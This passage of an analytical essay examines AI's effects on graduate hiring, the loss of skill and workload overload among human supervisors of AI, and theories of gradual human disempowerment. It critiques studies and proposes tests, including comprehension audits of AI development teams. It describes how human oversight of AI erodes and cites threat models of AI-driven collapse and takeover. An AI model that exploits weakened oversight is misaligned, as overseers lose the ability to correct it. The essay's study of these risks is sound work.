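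Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among young graduates in 2026. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) gives the rate as 7.3%, within the range between 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024. The rate also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

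This result is compatible with the payroll gap because employment in an occupation can fall without unemployment rising. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café is employed, and one who goes back to university drops out of Fairlie and Wu's group. The survey is also less precise. If it reached 2,000 such graduates each summer, chance alone could easily change the difference between two summers by 1.5 percentage points. Fairlie and Wu's finding is good evidence against a sudden, large rise in graduate unemployment, but weaker evidence about what kinds of jobs graduates are getting.

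The disagreement over the size of the payroll gap is more serious. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their sample with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 in the survey, where the margin of error included zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, both showing a gap of more than 20 points. They disagreed mainly on education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of that. The 19% figure therefore looks more reliable for private offices than for the whole country.

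Government employment records also show a decline. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared industries in each state and found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The main cause was a drop in hiring, as in the payroll study. But Tucker describes the drop as immediate, which makes it hard to attribute to AI, since few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. Some, however, may have stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

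### A survey question that doubled as a trend

Data on which firms use AI would be better evidence than exposure ratings, but the firms in ADP's data are anonymous, so the Stanford economists cannot tell which ones use it. They could only compare states, and found the sharpest declines where people use Claude most. Researchers in Denmark have more direct evidence because they can link surveys of AI use to official employment records. Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. However, the earnings and hours of people in work would not show whether employers had created fewer jobs.

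The US Census Bureau asks firms about their use of AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Employ America's *Don’t Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites the survey's first result, that 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023, to argue that graduates' prospects worsened too early for AI to be responsible.

That figure depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. A furniture maker whose office staff wrote advertisements with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. The survey now asks about use in any business function, so the same firm would answer yes. The reported share of businesses using AI went from about 10% under the old wording to about 18% under the new.

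Most of that jump came from the wording. Under the old question, the share had grown by about 6 points in a little over two years, so a reader who missed the change in wording would see nearly three years' growth in a few weeks. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which charts the spread of AI alongside electric motors and computers, mentions the change in its notes. A statistics office can avoid such a break by giving each wording to half of its sample for a few months and comparing the answers to learn how to convert one series into the other.

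If the broader question had raised the 2023 figure in the same proportion, it would have been about 7%. That is still low enough to support part of Employ America's argument. But the survey counts firms, not workers, so a shop with three employees has as much weight as a bank with 100,000 employees.

### Asking employers for the reason

Officials have also tried asking employers directly. Employers in New York State must give advance notice of large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" as a reason. A company that ticks the box must name the technology, such as AI. About 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed notices in roughly the first year, and none ticked the box.

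In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on layoffs, hiring and retraining due to AI, and on positions they left unfilled because of it. The Act is still a bill, so no one has to report under it and it has produced no data.

The empty boxes on New York's forms are poor evidence that nobody lost a job to AI, because companies have reasons both to understate and to overstate AI's role. A company that blames AI on a public form invites bad publicity and questions from politicians. The same company may prefer to cite AI when talking to investors, because it sounds better than falling sales or a hiring mistake. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing, though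 he invests in AI companies and so has an interest in that view. In October 2025, Amazon's announcement of about 14,000 corporate job cuts mentioned the transformative effect of AI. Days later, its chief executive told investors that AI was not really the reason, at least not yet.

Even an honest employer may not know how much AI affected a hiring decision. A manager who decides against hiring a junior accountant may have weighed a tight budget, a slow quarter and a new AI tool together. To say how much AI mattered, the manager would have to know what the firm would have done without the tool.

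Layoff notices would also miss most of the employment gap, even if they were accurate. The payroll study found that the gap came from reduced hiring, and that young workers in exposed jobs were leaving or losing them less often than before. The Senate bill's count of unfilled positions is a better way to measure hiring, but it would miss positions that nobody proposed, because they leave no paperwork.

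Records that employers already keep could provide better evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal source would cover all workers, be updated frequently, and include each person's age and occupation. US states already collect workers' quarterly pay from employers to run unemployment insurance, but few record occupations. Adding job titles to these records, and linking them to firms' answers to the Census Bureau's question on AI use, would let researchers compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not. This comparison would not prove that AI caused a change in employment, because firms that adopt AI differ from others in many ways, but it would not rely on anyone's stated motives.

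### Accountability when every decision is lawful

Suppose 10,000 firms each hire nine juniors a year instead of the ten they would once have hired. Together they have removed 10,000 jobs, but each has made an ordinary hiring decision that it doesn't have to justify. No rejected applicant can show that they would have got the missing job. American employers have no general duty to advertise a post or to keep a given number of junior staff, and the federal law against age discrimination protects only people aged 40 and over. The AI developer sold a product that worked as promised. In Bovens's terms, no actor owes anyone an explanation for the lost jobs.

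Governments are the exception, because voters already expect them to answer for unemployment that no single employer caused. A legislature could require its labour department to publish the gap for young workers by a fixed method and explain any large change. It could also set a threshold, so that if the gap stayed above, say, 15% for a year, the department would have to expand subsidies for first jobs or tell the legislature why it had not. Companies would only have to supply the data. Developers already know much about which occupations use their products and for which tasks, and Anthropic publishes some of this voluntarily.

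Governments can help young workers without finding anyone at fault. Under the US Trade Adjustment Assistance program, workers could get retraining and income support only if the Department of Labor certified that foreign trade had contributed to their job losses. A similar program for AI would require attributing job losses to AI, which economists cannot agree on, and it would exclude people who were never hired. Ordinary unemployment insurance has a similar gap because it generally requires a record of past earnings, which a new graduate lacks.

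The right remedy still depends on the cause. If remote work is the main problem, firms could fix much of it by bringing new staff into the office more often and supervising them better, which Lambert and Schindler see as a reason for optimism. If AI now does the tasks juniors used to learn from, firms will need another way to train them. Each firm can save money by leaving that training to its competitors, and the resulting shortage of experienced staff would appear only years later. Lower earnings in the meantime could also reduce young workers' political influence.

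Since 2017, Britain has dealt with a similar temptation by charging large employers a levy of 0.5% of their pay bill above £3 million. A firm can spend its levy on training apprentices and loses whatever it doesn't spend, so the government doesn't have to establish why a firm chose not to train anyone.

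## Skill loss and overload among the people who supervise AI

Firms that stop training juniors may later lack people who can tell when an AI system is wrong. Many safeguards depend on such people. A hospital can use software that points out possible tumours because a doctor makes the diagnosis, and a company can ship AI-written code because a programmer approves it. These safeguards fail if the doctor or programmer has lost the skill to spot mistakes or has no time to look for them. AI use may cause both problems without changing the person's formal duties, and it's possible that nobody will notice as long as the system is right.

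### Doctors working without their AI

Colonoscopy provides some of the best data on this. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals already track the share of examinations in which each doctor finds at least one. Newer software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. If AI caused that fall, then in about 1 patient in 17 the doctors missed an adenoma that they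 would have found a few months earlier.

Other changes in those months could have contributed to the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations at the four centres rose from 795 to 1,382 (counting those done with AI), and the new patients may have differed from the old ones. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. There were no data on how long doctors spent looking, so the fall could reflect either lost skill or haste. One of the centres that started with high detection rates had the largest fall, which may be partly regression to the mean, the tendency for an ordinary figure to follow an unusually high one.

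Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, by contrast, AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials exaggerate the benefit because they compare examinations using AI with unaided examinations by doctors whose skills AI has already weakened. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, though more of them were men, who tend to have more.

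A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The outcome was the number of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which can be counted without a laboratory test.

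| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly from start to end. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' performance could still have fallen by about five points, slightly less than the Polish loss. Those doctors also did not improve while they had the AI, and may not have relied on it much.

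Smaller studies also suggest that AI use does not erode skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with AI performed better, but they assessed only six doctors. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called another colonoscopy study reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study, which its researchers describe as a source of hypotheses. The evidence that experienced doctors lose their skill within months is therefore weak, but none of these studies followed doctors through many years of AI use.

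### Programmers who never learn the skill

People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial that began in a research programme at Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

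In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used AI averaged 50% on a test and those who worked without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned this skill by making more mistakes and fixing them.

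Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the second group may have been keener to learn. The trial is good evidence that people learn less in their first hour with a new tool if AI does the work. Because the quiz came straight after the tasks, the trial doesn't show whether they catch up later.

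Other studies with weaker designs have found similar patterns. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone, though those who struggled most may have asked more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite contest teams. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) acknowledges, this evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. AI companies' usage records cannot settle the question either, because they don't measure what people could do without AI.

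### Twice the code, fewer reviews

A supervisor who has lost no skill can still run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it into the product.

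Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month by April 2026, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. AI probably caused only part of the rise. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and estimated that AI multiplied the number of proposed changes by about 1.46.

The number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. AI tools took over much of the reviewing.

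| Share of all changes | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed the change | 19% | 84% |
| The company merged the change | 91% | 85% |

The number of code changes that no person reviewed grew faster than the percentages suggest, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those dates, unreviewed changes rose from 11 to about 99 on that scale.

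He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of changes left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all changes. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would probably have undone more changes if the new code had kept breaking the product.

Neither rate measures how well people review. Reviewers help decide what gets merged, so a reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate. The revert rate counts only changes that someone noticed were faulty and chose to undo. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, and reviewers stop 80 of them and let 20 through. The AI then improves so that only 40 are faulty, but hurried reviewers stop only half. Because 20 faulty changes still get through, the revert rate stays the same, even though reviewers now miss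 half of all faults instead of a fifth. He and colleagues warn that these rates also miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company's target counted only merged changes, so it measured the extra output but not the decline in how thoroughly people reviewed it.

Reviewers do not seem to be more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. At this company, changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found more comments on changes from four of the five coding agents it examined. But in the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people made with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source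 AI projects had fewer review comments per line as their output grew. These results are consistent with each other if reviewers still read changes carefully but read a smaller share of them.

### What a reviewer can do in two and a half minutes

Suppose an official checks an AI system's decisions on welfare claims for eight hours a day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. She can check 48 cases a day, so with 40 cases she can check them all and catch nearly every error. If her office uses the system to process 200, she has to approve 152 unread. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, there are four errors a day and she will catch about one of them, though she is still formally responsible for all 200 decisions.

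Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a widening gap between how fast AI multiplies decisions and how fast institutions can govern them. Organisations preserve the appearance of responsibility by keeping a human reviewer, even when that person can no longer examine the work. The essay cites the American health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly used a claims system to reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

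The essay proposes measuring "accountability elasticity", which is how much an institution's capacity to explain, stop and correct decisions grows relative to the number of decisions. At the company in He and colleagues' study, changes grew by 210% and reviewers by 50%, which gives a crude elasticity of 0.24. A value of 1 would mean that both had grown at the same rate.

Overloaded reviewers are also more tempted to trust the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect even skilled people. If the welfare system is right 98 times out of 100, agreeing is nearly always correct and always quicker. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

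Making people answerable for their decisions may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. But the official with 200 cases has no time to check more, even if she feels accountable.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

The EU's AI Act makes human supervision a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, including many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge must be able to:

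- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Under a separate article, organisations that use such systems must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

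The Act recognises automation bias, but awareness of a bias does not necessarily remove it. The Act sets no maximum caseload and does not require anyone to test whether supervisors catch errors. Bodkin and colleagues add that it does not specify well how much a supervisor has to understand. An office that gave a trained official 200 cases a day, or 2.4 minutes per case, could claim to comply. A regulator could answer that nobody can oversee a decision "effectively" in that time, but it would have to win that argument case by case.

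Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices a year later. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date probably applies to software that looks for polyps. Ordinary coding assistants generally fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 would not cover a company like the one He and colleagues studied.

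Hospitals that adopt AI before 2028 without first measuring how well their doctors work unaided will have no baseline for detecting a decline. They may also find it hard to use their right to switch the system off if their staff can no longer do the work well without it. Whole institutions could lose control in a similar way.

### Testing the supervisors

An employer can plant errors in the supervisors' queue and count how many they catch. Airports do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. This is the most direct test of whether supervision works, but it needs many planted errors. By Lehr's rule of thumb, detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% takes about 300 planted errors before the fall and 300 after it. At two planted errors per person per day, each count would take 150 working days for one official but five for a team of 30, so the test suits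 teams better than individuals.

The results can also overstate how well supervisors catch mistakes. Testers can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of, and staff may learn to recognise the planted ones. People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so adding errors can make supervisors more alert than they would be in ordinary work. This helps if the planting continues, but a team tested for one week a year may do much worse in the other weeks.

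Hospitals can measure how much skill doctors retain by having them work periodically without AI. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule such periods and audit performance with and without AI separately. They argue that when a tool does a task reliably, doctors who practise it less may turn their attention to something more useful. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

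Unaided results are easy to misread, as the change of patients in Poland showed. They also vary too much by chance to judge one person. In 100 examinations, a doctor whose true detection rate is 28% could score anywhere from about 19% to 37% by chance. And people may not work unaided when told to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. The researchers solved this by switching to another recruitment platform and recording screens, but employees might resent permanent screen recording.

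Override rates, the share of the system's suggestions that supervisors reject, are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A fall from 2% to 1% could mean that the AI now makes half as many mistakes or that the supervisor is checking less carefully. Even if the rate stays at 2%, supervisors may be rejecting good suggestions and approving bad ones. If managers set a target for overrides, staff can meet it by rejecting good suggestions. The rate is informative only if a second person re-examines a random sample of the approved cases. For the official with 200 cases a day, re-examining 5% at ten minutes each would take a colleague 100 minutes a day.

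Time per decision is useful mainly for identifying decisions made too quickly for any real review, such as a medical judgement in 1.2 seconds. Above that level, it reveals little about how carefully people checked. An average of 2.4 minutes across 200 decisions could come from 48 thorough checks and 152 blind approvals, or from 200 hasty reviews. Longer times don't necessarily mean more careful review either. At the company that doubled its output, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, but some of that time may have been spent waiting in a queue.

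Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether staff at AI companies that use AI to build its successors understand the work they approve. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. In a "comprehension audit", independent auditors would pick an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible without letting them use AI. If nobody on the team understood a key part of it, the team would have to pause that work, and any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

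Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for advanced AI that makes such understanding a condition for continuing work. Their own scheme is still a proposal, and staff who didn't understand the work when they approved it might still prepare for the interview. An engineer could also explain a design perfectly but have missed a fault in one of the hundreds of changes that went into it.

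## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

A company whose engineers no longer understand their AI's work still has the formal power to stop using it. Some researchers worry that people could similarly keep formal power over whole economies and governments but no longer be able to change much. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen, perhaps permanently, even if no AI system ever seizes power or disobeys its owner.

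### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions serve people: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people in order to function. An employer has to pay workers enough that they turn up, and what those workers buy with their wages then determines much of what other firms produce. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to educate people and avoid provoking them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

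The closest real example is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than taxes. Such governments need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government's need for taxpayers cannot be the only thing that keeps it responsive.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken the need for people in three areas:

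- **The economy.** If AI does most of the work, most income goes to whoever owns the AI. Household spending, now about 70% of US GDP, would then have less influence on what firms make. Firms that insist on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals.
- **The state.** A government could live on taxes from AI profits. It could also replace soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders, with machines.
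- **Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read content could keep such an idea going.

Losses in one area also make the others harder to defend. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it protects people's spending power but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, firms that have grown rich from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising. At the end of this process, people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They might still be rich but have a shrinking say in a booming economy, or they might be unable to afford land and energy because AI operations outbid them.

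The historical part of this argument is plausible, and the competitive pressure to delegate is already visible. The forecast that AI will replace people in nearly all of these roles is much less certain. The employment data on young workers cover only a small part of that forecast, and even large job losses would not show that people could never regain their influence. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but do not estimate its probability.

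### Kasirzadeh's route through collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another slow route to catastrophe. In her accumulative account of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Many other accounts involve one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking over.

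Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The process Kulveit and colleagues describe needs neither a trigger nor a collapse, so it may be harder to detect by counting incidents than Kasirzadeh's scenario. Her scenario involves mostly harms that people would recognise at the time, such as frauds and security breaches, and an agency that counted incidents could see many of them building up. The same agency might record the changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues as higher productivity and shorter queues.

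Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, as financial regulators do to track risks to the whole banking system. She answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by arguing that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That is a good argument for trying, but it does not show that the monitoring would work. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which warning signs would show that society was near one.

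### Why no incident marks the loss

A hypothetical city housing department starts using AI to draft letters. Two years later the system ranks applications, then it decides the simple ones, and eventually it proposes changes to the rules. Waiting times fall at each step, and the council approves each step in public. After ten years the council can still vote to change the rules, but nobody on its staff can predict what a change would do without asking the system.

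People could gradually lose influence over institutions without any single step counting as an incident. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that each act of delegation can be reasonable while the combined effect weakens people's ability to challenge decisions. Formal authority could then outlast real influence. They add that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep the right to revise the arrangement and a workable alternative to it.

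Whose influence an observer measures also matters. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. It comes in degrees and can differ between people and between levels of decision. The housing department might become better at meeting the council's targets while tenants find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough.

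There is no good baseline for measuring human influence over institutions. Companies lobbied governments and officials ignored citizens long before chatbots existed, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often lack an external reference point for judging how well an institution serves people. Anthropic's study of conversations with its chatbot found individuals handing personal decisions over to it, but such logs do not show how much a ministry has delegated to AI.

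### Five possible indicators

Governments could watch several quantities that would probably change if people were losing influence. All of them can also change for other reasons.

**Labour's share of income** is the part of national income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% in the United States and describe it as stable for over a century. A steep fall would be evidence that the economy depended less on human work. But the share can also fall because large firms gain market power, unions weaken or production moves abroad. According to official figures, it fell by several percentage points in the US business sector in the decade after 2000, long before ChatGPT. Rising wages could also mislead, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

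**Governments' dependence on income tax** directly tests the comparison with oil states. Suppose income tax brings in $50 billion of a government's $100 billion in revenue, and taxes on AI profits then add $50 billion. Income tax falls from half of revenue to a third, although citizens pay as much as before. By Kulveit and colleagues' argument, this is still a warning, because the government would now lose a smaller share of its revenue if citizens stopped cooperating. But the share would also fall if the government cut income tax and raised sales tax, or if more of the population retired. A better indicator would combine all taxes on people's work and spending and report taxes on AI profits separately, which requires deciding which profits come from AI.

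The share of decisions made without human review is a more direct measure of lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. The restriction to major decisions matters because routine ones can dominate the total. If a city automates a million parking permits and leaves 10,000 child protection cases to social workers, 99% of its decisions have no human review, but few people would say it had lost control. The share can also be misleadingly low if officials approve AI recommendations without reading them. A useful measure would have to weight decisions by importance and check whether officials actually reviewed them.

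**The success rate of appeals** might show whether people can still get a decision changed. Like an override rate, it can fall because the system has improved or because reviewers check less carefully. It can also fall because AI has made it easy to write hopeless appeals. The rate leaves out people who never appeal, so an auditor should also have people review a random sample of refusals and decide each case again. If they found that 10% of refusals were wrong, but appeals had reversed only 1% of all refusals, at least nine in ten of the people wrongly refused would have received no remedy.

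**The difficulty of switching a system off** is the best of the five measures for judging whether people could take decisions back from it. Suppose the housing department once had 100 caseworkers, who each handled 100 cases a week, and now keeps 20 of them alongside its AI. If it switched the AI off, 8,000 cases a week would go unhandled. Hiring and training 80 people might take six months, by which time the backlog would be about 208,000 cases. Exit fees and a shortage of workers can also make switching off harder. A system may be hard to switch off simply because it is useful, as with electricity. Switching off could also look easy because another company's AI could take over the next day, but that would not restore the staff's ability to do the work.

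The indicators would be more informative together, because a change in any one of them may have a cause other than AI. An oil boom, for example, changes a government's revenue but has no obvious effect on appeals against housing decisions. If most of the indicators worsened in places that delegated heavily to AI and stayed steady in similar places that did not, AI would be a more likely cause. Nobody knows what level should count as dangerous, though, so any threshold would be a political choice.

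### Two attempts at numbers

Sienicki and Sienicki define two measures of human agency. H is how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Q is the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence if a specified harmful process takes place.

A city that lets AI make most of its decisions but keeps trained staff and regularly practises working without AI has a low H and probably a high Q. Another city might still make most decisions itself but have closed the courses that train its officials. Its H is higher today, but human influence there may be harder to restore once lost.

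Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate either quantity, and they say the scale for H is uncalibrated. Anyone estimating H would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of influence. Suppose a country scores 0.9 for influence over its courts and 0.5 for influence over its markets. Its average is 0.7 with equal weights but 0.6 if markets get three quarters of the weight, although nothing in the country has changed. Estimates of Q would be even less reliable, because there are no past cases of AI-driven disempowerment from which to calculate how often people recover.

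Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, does supply numbers. The paper concerns a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Sahoo argues that governments chase crises that attract attention and neglect long-term expertise. As that expertise fades, they delegate more to AI, which erodes it further. The model updates an institution's capacity to question AI recommendations, C, once a year:

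next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U)

D is the share of decisions delegated to AI, and U is 1 if staff don't use their own capacity and 0 if they do. With full delegation and no practice (D = 1 and U = 1), capacity falls by 17% a year. It halves in less than four years and falls to about 6% of its original level after 15 years. In Sahoo's main scenario, institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years.

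Sahoo bases the 8% mainly on studies of outsourcing, including the privatisation of British prisons and the Pentagon's use of contractors, and the 9% on research into fading skills and organisational memory. None of these studies measured a government that had delegated decisions to AGI, since no such government exists.

Sahoo's use of this research also raises doubts. The skill studies supposedly found losses of 5% to 20% a month, which would compound to 46% to 93% a year, but Sahoo converts them to 8% to 12% a year. One source for the decay of complex skills is a paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. A source Sahoo cites for what organisations lose when staff change roles has a title about superintelligence and corporate capitalism, and Kulveit and colleagues cite it on that subject.

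A bigger problem is that the equation has no term for recovery, so hiring and training can never increase staff capacity. This is why the point of no return arrives at every rate Sahoo tries, after anything from 8 to 50 years, although Sahoo presents it as a robust result. If training added back 10% of the original capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 59% even with full delegation and no practice. If it added 17%, capacity would not decline at all.

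Sahoo also tests the argument on US federal budgets, and reports that spending on prevention fell by 39% between 2007 and 2024 after adjusting for inflation. This may be evidence that governments neglect prevention after a crisis, but for most of that period they could not have delegated much to modern AI. The paper describes the change as a fall from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, but its dollar amounts imply a total of about $175 billion, while the US government spends trillions.

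Sahoo acknowledges that the rates are uncertain and that a single country's budget cannot validate the model, but a graph in the paper shows the point of no return at 18 years, plus or minus three. That margin is far narrower than the range of 8 to 50 years, so a reader who saw only the graph would think researchers knew much more than they do.

The model is still useful as a list of things to measure. If an office tested its staff without AI every year, as hospitals could do with doctors, it would eventually be able to measure how fast its own staff's skills decline. It could also compare teams that practise often with teams that rarely do.

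### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for leaving out how societies react to technology. He argues that feedback in their scenarios always makes the danger worse. He thinks people who saw their influence shrinking would organise against it, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–1812 and farm workers did in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike to demand limits on AI. He also expects differences between countries to persist, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

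This is a strong objection to the idea that people would gradually lose power without resisting. Resistance would also give monitors more evidence, since strikes and protests are easy to see and differences between countries would provide comparison groups. But Jedlička also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause severe social conflict, and he notes that early decisions about a technology can be very hard to reverse.

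He overstates his case a little in saying that the scenarios contain only harmful feedback. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still intervene, and they suggest how. Their paper also contains replies to much of his criticism. They expect any company or country that holds back to lose out to competitors, which could reduce the differences between countries over time. They also argue that AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

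The machine-breakers are a mixed precedent, since Jedlička himself says their direct impact was often short-lived. British workers later gained a great deal through unions and the vote, but a union's power comes mainly from employers needing its members. The Hollywood strike worked partly because studios needed writers. If AI could do the members' work, a strike would do the employer little harm. The disagreement therefore depends largely on timing, because Jedlička's objection is convincing while people still have something to withhold, but much less so afterwards. Neither side has evidence about whether people would notice the loss of influence in time.

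### Accountability when nobody did wrong

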